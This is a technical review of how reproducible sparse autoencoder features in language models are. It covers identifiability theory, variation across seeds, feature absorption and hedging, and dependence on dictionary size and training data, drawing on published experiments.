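For 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.78%. With 64 active features per token, average co-occurrence is 0.38%, so even independent features would meet the condition by only a factor of two. Related features violate it. If a model represents both "dog" and "labrador", "dog" is active on 100% of the tokens where "labrador" is. The threshold also seems to matter in practice, since the share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt n$ in the paper's simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions.

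A second theorem in the paper shows that a simplified training procedure finds the true directions. It assumes random Gaussian directions, a fixed negative bias and an output scale so small that the latents learn independently. With 384 features, three active per token and each latent active on 1% of tokens, its formula requires about 384 million latents. The simulations succeeded with around a thousand, because latents that interact in training avoid learning the same feature twice. The theorem leaves out this interaction, so it omits much of what happens in an ordinary SAE.

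Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose. He asks what must hold at any local optimum of the L1 objective when the codes are free, with no encoder to restrict them. For a pair of latents, his condition reduces to a simple inequality. Let $m$ be the second latent's mean over all tokens, and let $a$ and $b$ be its smallest and largest values on tokens where the first latent is zero. If the second latent is zero on some token, then

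$$\frac{a}{m} \le 1 - \cos\theta \le \frac{b}{m},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their decoder directions. Independent sparse latents satisfy this at any angle, because $a$ is zero and $b$ is many times the mean. Now let the first latent be "dog" and the second "labrador". When "dog" is zero, "labrador" is too, so $a=b=0$ and $\cos\theta$ must be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both as separate directions. It can have a latent for each breed, or a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors. If it has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, it mixes some of the labrador direction into "dog".

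This holds however the model represents dogs. Even if a model used "dog" and "labrador" as two separate variables, the best dictionary under this objective would not return them.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE violated it on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and increasingly on layers further from the eighth. The result on the SAE's own data is consistent with the SAE having reached a local optimum in training, but the test is lenient. It depends on the range of a latent's values, not how often they occur, so a single token with "labrador" active and "dog" off can be enough for the pair to pass.

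Very wide dictionaries raise a different problem. With enough latents, the L1 optimum gives every distinct direction in the data, measured from the SAE's bias, its own latent. For example, suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit directions. Coding it with one latent per direction gives an L1 penalty of 2, whereas a single latent aligned with the activation gives $\sqrt2$. With enough latents, the optimisation problem also becomes convex, in a suitable form, so every local optimum is global. The proof requires $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activations, or 500 billion for a million activations. However, such a dictionary just lists the data, which the classical theorems avoid by limiting the dictionary's size.

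### Exact sparsity and the best solution

Activations also don't meet the theorems' most common assumption, that the data have an exact or nearly exact sparse code. At an FVU of 0.35, the upper limit for Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, the reconstruction error is typically about 59% as long as the centred activation. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows only errors below a threshold, which shrinks as sets of directions get closer to being linearly dependent.

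The unexplained part might be dense, meaning that it uses many directions on every token. A few dense directions would barely affect the spark argument, since they would increase $k$ only slightly. But a dense component spread over several hundred dimensions would push $k$ past the limit of 384, and exact sparse codes would no longer be guaranteed to be unique.

Even with perfectly sparse data, an SAE may be unable to compute the right codes. Donoho and Elad (2003) note in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* that finding the sparsest code in a general dictionary requires a combinatorial search. An SAE's encoder applies only one matrix and one threshold. For example, suppose a TopK SAE has the true dictionary of 16,384 random directions, uses the same directions in its encoder, and receives an activation with 64 features of value 1.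 An active latent scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29 from interference. An inactive latent scores 0 on average with the same standard deviation, but there are 16,320 of them, so about 21 of the 64 latents that the SAE selects would be wrong. The reconstruction error would then be nonzero, and the uniqueness theorems would no longer apply to the solution that training finds.

Training can also fail to find the best solution the architecture allows. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 activations from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, so the spark condition almost certainly held. Ordinary TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.479. The sample was far smaller than the 450 million activations in Hillar and Sommer's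 theorem, but lack of data was probably not the main obstacle, because an SAE trained with a different loss on the same data reached 0.814 and had less than a third of the reconstruction error.

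## How far sparse autoencoder features change with the random seed

The theorems don't determine how much two training runs on a real language model will differ, so researchers have measured it. They train the same SAE several times from different random initial weights, match the latents across runs and count how many recur. In published results, the share of latents that recur ranges from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in the SAEs and in the definition of a match.

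### Nine runs on one layer

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Every SAE received the same tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights.

The first two runs shared 42% of their latents. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in the other run for both encoder and decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

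The matched pairs formed two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. Latents in high-similarity pairs tended to be active in similar contexts, while those in low-similarity pairs usually had unrelated meanings. A cut-off therefore makes more sense than it would if the similarities were spread smoothly. In an earlier post on the project, EleutherAI explains that it chose 0.7 because this excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. In that post, 53% of latents were shared, compared with 42% in the paper, for SAEs of the same size trained on the same layer and amount of data. Neither publication explains the difference, so the second digit of either figure probably means little.

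Seven more runs brought the total to nine. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no counterpart. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. If 42% is typical of all pairs of runs, the 65% of latents that recur at all appear in about five of the other eight runs on average.

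The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A power law with a constant offset fitted the decline much better than one without. This suggests that some latents would appear in only one run however many runs were added, but nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

The overlap was lower still in the largest model tested, Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one of its feed-forward blocks, shared only 30% of their latents. The model, training text and dictionary size all changed at once, so it is unclear which of them lowered the overlap.

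### Which latents recur

Some latents that appear in only one run are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples, then use it to identify which texts activated the latent in an equal mix of activating and non-activating texts. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it may not be typical.

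When a latent from one SAE has no match in a second, several of the second SAE's latents may still jointly carry the same information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable latents can reflect subspaces that recur across seeds.

Latents that are active more often tend to be more stable across seeds. Song and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, found an average similarity of 0.51 between matched latents in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent. Their synthetic tests suggest that rare features are less stable because they receive too few latents to be represented reliably. When some clusters of features were more common than others and the SAE had too few latents for all of them, the number of latents per cluster rose roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster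 twice as common received about 2.6 times as many latents.

Paulo and Belrose found that their most active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and their least active ones had none, but many unmatched latents were active more often than some latents that recurred in every run.

Latents that lie close to others in the same dictionary tend to be more stable, and this closeness predicts stability better than activation frequency does. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and measured each latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had the higher average similarity 82% of the time, while activation frequency identified the stable one 61% of the time. Combining six statistics from a single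 run gave 87%. The researchers had expected latents in crowded regions to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for directions to rotate.

Matched latents were also active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their values was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This makes it less likely that latents matched by chance because they were in dense regions, where a latent has many similar directions nearby.

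### Dictionary size, active latents and training time

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings one at a time. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with larger $k$, the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. It was almost constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

EleutherAI's post shows that the effect of dictionary size does not depend entirely on the 0.7 similarity threshold. Even when a latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, regardless of similarity, more than 30% were unshared at 131,000 latents. Matching dictionaries of that size took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory, which is one reason there are few one-to-one comparisons of larger SAEs.

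Lim and colleagues found the same effect of $k$ in smaller SAEs. They called a latent stable if its nearest neighbour in each of two other runs had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$. Dead and rarely active latents explain part of the drop at $k=256$, where only 21% of latents were active at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. But even among live latents, only about 16% were stable.

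In the same experiments, overlap between runs increased greatly with longer training. Among the latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. A low overlap can therefore mean that training stopped too early.

### Reports of higher stability

Some earlier studies found SAEs to be much more stable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and found similar latents across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose say that earlier GPT-2 work of this kind found more than 90% of latents to be shared. They suggest that the earlier work's smaller dictionaries and older architecture explain the contrast with their own results.

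Dictionary size is a doubtful explanation for the overlap between seeds in Braun and colleagues' SAEs. Their dictionary started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, although only about 26,000 stayed alive. The evidence for architecture is stronger because Paulo and Belrose tested it on GPT-2, where SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

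How much the latents vary across seeds also depends on the training objective. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's output probabilities, without reconstructing the activations. These SAEs learned quite different latents from different seeds, so many sets of directions can apparently support nearly the same output. When they added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers, the latents became similar across seeds again.

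Song and colleagues argue from their results that high consistency is attainable and should be a research priority. Labelling latents takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels only if the same latents appear again in the next run. Methods that steer a model or remove a concept with a single latent also rely on that latent being well defined. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a universal list of features. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if it is stable. They accept single runs for exploration but want causal and safety claims to be supported by measured stability.

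Song and colleagues' main evidence is an average decoder similarity of 0.82 between TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 for SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. These are the best results from a search over training settings, so they show that such values are attainable but not that they are typical. On Pythia the best value of $k$ was 20, the smallest they tried. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that too small a $k$ can lead every run to the same mixed latents, and Song and colleagues warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may indicate consistent but incomplete recovery.

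They also rank the architectures in the opposite order from Paulo and Belrose. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had an average similarity of only 0.47 on Pythia, the lowest of the seven types they compared. One likely reason is that their average includes dead latents, which were common in these SAEs. For example, if 40% of the latents were dead and matched at 0.1, while the rest matched at 0.72, the average would be 0.47. The comparison also used the most consistent setting for each architecture rather than equal sparsity. Neither study settles which architecture is more stable in general. (Song and colleagues attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs.)

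### What each measure counts

Ranking SAEs by the average similarity of their matched latents can give a different order from ranking them by the share of latents above a similarity threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and every latent in one pair of runs matches at 0.69, while in another pair 42% match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.30. The first pair has the higher average, 0.69 compared with 0.57, but none of its latents pass the threshold, while 42% of the second pair's do.

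The average similarity in Song and colleagues' data does not determine how many pairs match closely. Of 16,383 matched pairs, 13,640 had a decoder similarity of at least 0.58. If the average over these pairs was 0.82, the share above 0.7 could be anywhere from 54% to 83%, and adding a requirement on the encoder could lower it further. Their result is therefore compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, especially since the SAEs differed in size and in the activations they reconstructed.

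The matching rule affects how many latents are matched when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Suppose run A has two latents for "yellow" and one for "percent", while run B has one each for "yellow", "percent" and "births". Nearest-neighbour matching matches all three latents in A to a counterpart in B, but only two of the three in B to a counterpart in A. One-to-one matching gives two pairs in either direction. Lim and colleagues found that near-duplicates are rare, which fits the small difference between the two rules in Paulo and Belrose's data.

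Encoder and decoder vectors can also differ in how similar they are across runs, because a latent's encoder vector depends on the other latents' directions too. Suppose both runs contain the decoder direction $(1,0)$, and the only other latent has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ in one run and $(0.6, -0.8)$ in the other. To read off the first latent's value without interference, the encoder vector must be $(1, -0.75)$ in the first run and $(1, 0.75)$ in the second. The cosine similarity between runs is then 1 for the first latent's decoder vectors but 0.28 for its encoder vectors.

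Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report several measures for the same SAEs. In one test on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder neighbour with similarity above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's full rule. That rule also requires one-to-one matching and tests the encoder, so the figures do not show which requirement excluded the rest of the 48%.

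The table compares results for TopK SAEs on Pythia models.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward output | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity, one-to-one | 0.82 |
| Lim and colleagues, $k=64$ | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Nearest decoder neighbour at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
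| Jedryszek and Crook, $k=40$ to $320$ | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder neighbour above 0.7 | Under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, $k=40$ to $320$ | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Paulo and Belrose's full rule | Under 2% |

The definition of a match cannot explain all of these differences. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook studied the same layer of the same model with similar decoder measures, yet one result is 64% and the other is under 10%. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, and the training procedures differed too. (Their figures here are for SAEs without the weight penalty that they propose as a remedy.)

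Song and colleagues, like Jedryszek and Crook, use the absolute value of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though flipping a feature's sign is not a trivial change in a ReLU or TopK SAE.

Chance matches are not a serious concern at a threshold of 0.7, whatever the measure. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other run, no latent had a match above the threshold.

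### Agreement from a common seed

Agreement can also be too high if the runs share more than their data. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, and found good correspondence. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

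A small calculation shows how a common start creates similarity. Let $w_0$ be a latent's initial direction, and suppose training in two layers leads to the unit directions

$$w = \sqrt{a}\,w_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,u, \qquad w' = \sqrt{a}\,w_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,u',$$

where $w_0$, $u$ and $u'$ are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of $w$ and $w'$ is exactly $a$. If 70% of the squared length still comes from the initial direction, the pair passes the 0.7 threshold even though training taught the two latents nothing in common. A latent that never moved would match perfectly.

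Shared initial weights can affect the learned features even after training has erased their initial directions. Adjacent layers have similar residual streams, so two SAEs with the same initial weights may settle into corresponding local optima. Some of the cross-layer matches may still reflect features that the layers share. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a different seed for each layer to find out.

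The order of the training data can also change the features, though less than the seed does. Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed across runs, as did Lim and colleagues, who note that this probably makes latents easier to match. Runs that differ in both seed and data order might agree even less.

### Which causes a seed test can separate

When runs on the same tokens learn different features, the cause could be ties between optima, local optima or unfinished training, but not sampling error. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local optima, and suggest that TopK may be less stable across seeds than ReLU because its activation function is discontinuous. This is plausible, but the number of shared latents alone cannot distinguish local optima from ties. A difference in final loss between runs would point to local optima, though equal losses would not rule them out, because many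 local optima could be almost equally good.

The effects of the training settings narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Overlap increases with training time, which shows that some of the disagreement comes from runs that have not converged. Overlap decreases with dictionary size, which fits the idea that surplus latents have no fixed role, but this would also happen if larger dictionaries added rare features that are hard to learn. A larger $k$ can create ties, as in example A, though in Lim and colleagues' experiment it also left far fewer latents active.

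EleutherAI's post suggested another cause, feature absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for "lion", takes over part of the role of a general one, such as "starts with L". Different runs might absorb different words. Paulo and Belrose later argued that this is probably not the main cause, partly because longer training increases absorption but reduces the disagreement between seeds.

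PCA with an exact eigenvalue solver does not start from random weights, so it returns the same components every time it is run on the same activations. Testing its reproducibility requires a second sample of documents, so a fair comparison with SAEs would have to change their training documents as well as their seed.

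## How features change with dictionary size and training data

SAE runs that differ only in their seed have the same objective and training data. Researchers also choose the number of latents and the training text, and either choice can change which latents an SAE learns, even if the seed makes no difference.

With PCA, the number of components is a harmless choice. Suppose a covariance matrix has eigenvalues 5, 3 and 2. The best one-dimensional approximation is the line along PC1, with an FVU of 0.5. The best two-dimensional one is the plane of PC1 and PC2, with an FVU of 0.2. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the best $k$-dimensional subspace $V_k$ always lies inside the next one:

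$$V_k = \mathrm{span}(u_1,\dots,u_k) \subset V_{k+1}.$$

Computing another principal component adds one direction and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so someone who has labelled 100 components can compute 100 more without revising any labels.

SAEs of different sizes need not be nested in this way. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "is the word *short*", with perpendicular directions of length one. The second feature never occurs without the first. Suppose 30% of activations equal $f_1$, 10% equal $f_1+f_2$ and the rest are zero. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use these proportions to study an SAE with a single latent, whose encoder and decoder share one unit direction $l$. If $l$ has a non-negative inner product with both kinds of activation, the average squared error is

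$$\mathbb{E}\|a\|^2 - l^\top M\, l, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\,aa^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best $l$ is therefore the top eigenvector of $M$, about $(0.96,\ 0.29)$, which is also the first principal component of the uncentred data. It points 17° away from $f_1$.

When a second direction is allowed, PCA keeps its first direction and adds the perpendicular one. An SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights can reach zero error in at least two ways. It can learn $f_1$ and $f_2$, or it can learn $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and switch the first latent off whenever the second is on. The average L1 penalty is $0.3 + 0.1\times 2 = 0.5$ for the first solution and $0.3 + 0.1\times\sqrt2 \approx 0.44$ for the second, so the second has the lower loss. It replaces the original latent at 17° with latents at 0° and 45°, neither of which is $f_2$.

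### Splitting and absorption

The mildest change in a larger dictionary is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one broad latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm, since a researcher can combine the two latents to detect tokens that start with either form of the letter.

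Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the tokens it should cover. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6510 appears to respond to tokens that start with S, and it classifies them with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would be perfect). But it doesn't activate on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead.

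The sparsity term rewards this arrangement, as the following steps show.

1. With one latent per feature, the token "short" needs two active latents, "starts with S" and "short".
2. The SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent. This never causes an error, because "short" always starts with S.
3. The "starts with S" latent is now redundant on this token, so its encoder can learn a negative weight for "short" and switch it off.
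4. The reconstruction is the same as before, with one active latent instead of two. An L1 penalty falls, and a TopK SAE can use the free place for something else.

The second step depends on the hierarchy, because the reverse, adding the "short" direction to the "starts with S" latent, would cause errors on every other word that starts with S. In a synthetic test with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the broader one but still recovered the other two features.

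Latent 1085 carries the spelling information in the language model. Its cosine similarity to a "starts with S" direction found by a linear classifier is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other tokens. Setting latent 1085 to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

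To measure how common feature absorption is, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each letter and looked for tokens that it classified correctly even though none of the letter's own latents was active. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the classifier got right. This rate is conservative because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It was above zero in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once.

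*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption rates for SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. The rate was 13.9% with 20 active latents and 2.6% with 160, even though these SAEs are of a type designed to reduce absorption.

Absorption also weakens the evidence from matching decoder directions. Two dictionaries of different sizes can both contain a "starts with S" latent with the same decoder direction, yet the latent in the larger dictionary may fail to activate on many more words that start with S.

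### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The 17° tilt in the one-latent example has a different cause, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of that feature into the latent for a correlated one. Unlike absorption, which is caused by sparsity and requires a strict hierarchy between features, hedging is caused by reconstruction error and requires only a correlation. It also affects the encoder and decoder alike. An SAE with too few *active* latents mixes features in a similar way, but hedging happens because the dictionary itself is too small.

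In their other synthetic tests, the mixture depended on how the features co-occurred. When the second feature was less likely to occur alongside the first, the latent included a negative component of the second. When the features were independent, the latent contained none of the second feature, but the SAE's constant bias vector included 0.2 of it, equal to the feature's probability. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented hedging between weakly correlated features, but not between hierarchical or negatively correlated ones.

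The true features of a real model are unknown, so the researchers looked for hedging by enlarging trained SAEs. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training for 250 million tokens. As a control, they trained the original SAEs for just as long without the extra latents. They then compared the old latents' decoder directions in the enlarged and control SAEs, measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the result for random directions.

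Hedging was above zero at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much stronger at 4,096 and below. One test added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so there may be no size that avoids both. Some newer SAEs are nested like PCA, with the first few latents trained to work without the rest, but those latents then form a narrow dictionary and hedge more.

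### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a final list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). Their main experiments used eight SAEs for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

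"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests the completeness of SAEs by "stitching", which means inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's error falls, the latent is "novel", because it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a "reconstruction latent", because the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the paper classifies a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. Inserting such a latent usually reduced the error.

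Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Two SAEs of the same size had close counterparts for 94% of their latents, so variation between runs accounts for little of the 43%. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent is active than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher.

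Leask and colleagues grouped reconstruction latents with a similarity above 0.7 across the two dictionaries and swapped whole groups. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that a larger dictionary uses part of its capacity to represent information the smaller one already captured, but more sparsely. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they turned the smallest SAE step by step into one with 12,288 latents.

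The threshold separating the two kinds of latent is a rule of thumb, and 0.4 worked better than 0.7 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The exact share of novel latents therefore matters less than the finding that inserting them reduces the error. The largest SAE is also still far from complete, since the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and only to 1.14 with 98,304.

Latents in larger dictionaries can be less atomic, because one latent can combine features that the model represents separately. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and shape, and activate two for each coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one. Both reconstruct perfectly, but the larger one is sparser. Unlike absorption, this doesn't require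 a hierarchy between features, because colour and shape can be independent.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model a description of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size to the meta-SAE, which supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries combine those in small ones.

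The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its decomposition omits much of what distinguishes these latents. A meta-SAE is also designed to find components that latents share, so it would find a "science" direction whether the model builds its representation of Einstein from science or just places related people close together.

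### Whether several levels of detail can all be right

These differences would matter less if dictionaries of different sizes described the same structure at different levels of detail. A small SAE might return broad categories such as "dog" and a large one narrower categories such as "labrador", and neither would be wrong.

If larger dictionaries only split latents, there could still be a single true list of features, made up of every latent in a tree. For example, if the latents for capital and lowercase "L" together cover what a "starts with L" latent covered, all three fit into one tree, and the dictionary size only determines how far down the tree the SAE goes.

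The other changes do not fit this picture. A "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" isn't a level of detail in any sensible classification. The latent at 17° in the one-latent example is a compromise that depends on how often "short" occurs, rather than a category. "Blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square", so it has no single place in a tree. Leask and colleagues found real cases like this, where a latent from a larger SAE was similar to several latents in a smaller one.

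Pooling the latents from dictionaries of every size would not help. For the coloured shapes, the pooled list has fifteen entries, and the SAE objective does not identify which six are basic. Larger dictionaries would also keep adding entries, because at the L1 optimum a wide enough dictionary has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data.

Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a dictionary size according to the task. In their tests of single latents as classifiers, the effect of dictionary size varied from dataset to dataset. Choosing a size for each task is a reasonable way to use SAEs, but it means giving up the claim that they find a single list of features. Another method might still find canonical units in language models, but Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist.

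### Dependence on the corpus

Changing the training corpus changes the distribution of activations, so the best SAE dictionary can change even if the SAE is identifiable on each corpus. PCA components can also change with the corpus.

Kissane and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SAEs depend strongly on their training dataset. Informal experiments on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, using TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, indicate the size of the effect. Two SAEs that differed only in seed had close counterparts for about 55% of their latents. When the seed was the same but the corpora differed, the share was 29% for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections of text, and 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Changing the architecture or the number of active latents had a smaller effect than changing the corpus.

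An unmatched latent can mean that one dictionary lacks a feature or that the two dictionaries represent it differently. The one-latent example shows both cases. If the word "short" never occurs in the training corpus, the latent points exactly along $f_1$, and the dictionary contains nothing of $f_2$. If "short" is common, so that 10% of activations equal $f_1$ and 30% equal $f_1+f_2$, the best direction is 40° from $f_1$ instead of 17°. The model and its features are the same in both corpora, but the SAE represents them differently.

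Stitching can help tell these cases apart. When a latent from one SAE has no counterpart in another, we run the second SAE on tokens where the latent is active. If the second SAE's error rises sharply on those tokens and falls when we insert the latent, as with "make sure", the second SAE lacks the latent's information. If it reconstructs those tokens as well as others, a combination of its own latents probably already carries that information. The first SAE's latent may also be a combination, such as "blue square", of features that the second SAE represents separately.

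The GPT-2 SAEs reconstructed activations on text from one another's corpora reasonably well, which suggests that many of their unmatched latents represent the same information in different ways. But average error is a poor test of whether an SAE has lost a rare feature. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token, losing it completely raises the overall FVU by only about 0.00001. Detecting the loss requires measuring error on the tokens where the feature is active.

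Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before passing the text to the language model, in order to break up words that often occur together. With 20 active latents, absorption fell from 13.9% to 11.5% on Pythia-160M and from 9.2% to 5.4% on Gemma 2 2B, but with 80 active latents on Gemma it rose from 1.0% to 2.7%. Breaking up words that happen to occur together does not fully explain the reductions, because masking the token "short" also removes its first letter and so cannot separate the two.

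### Dependence on the number of training tokens

Training on more text from the same corpus reduces sampling error without changing the objective. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch.

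| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The SAEs' performance approached the reference much sooner. One measure of performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much of the language model's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the average difference from the reference was 0.007 with 5 million activations and 0.002 with 25 million. An SAE can therefore score almost the same as another on this measure while sharing only 2% of its latents.

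Even at 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents, though only 2% were shared. Latents paired by both matchings can still have different meanings. In one such pair from a ReLU SAE, the small-sample latent responded to words about medicine and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

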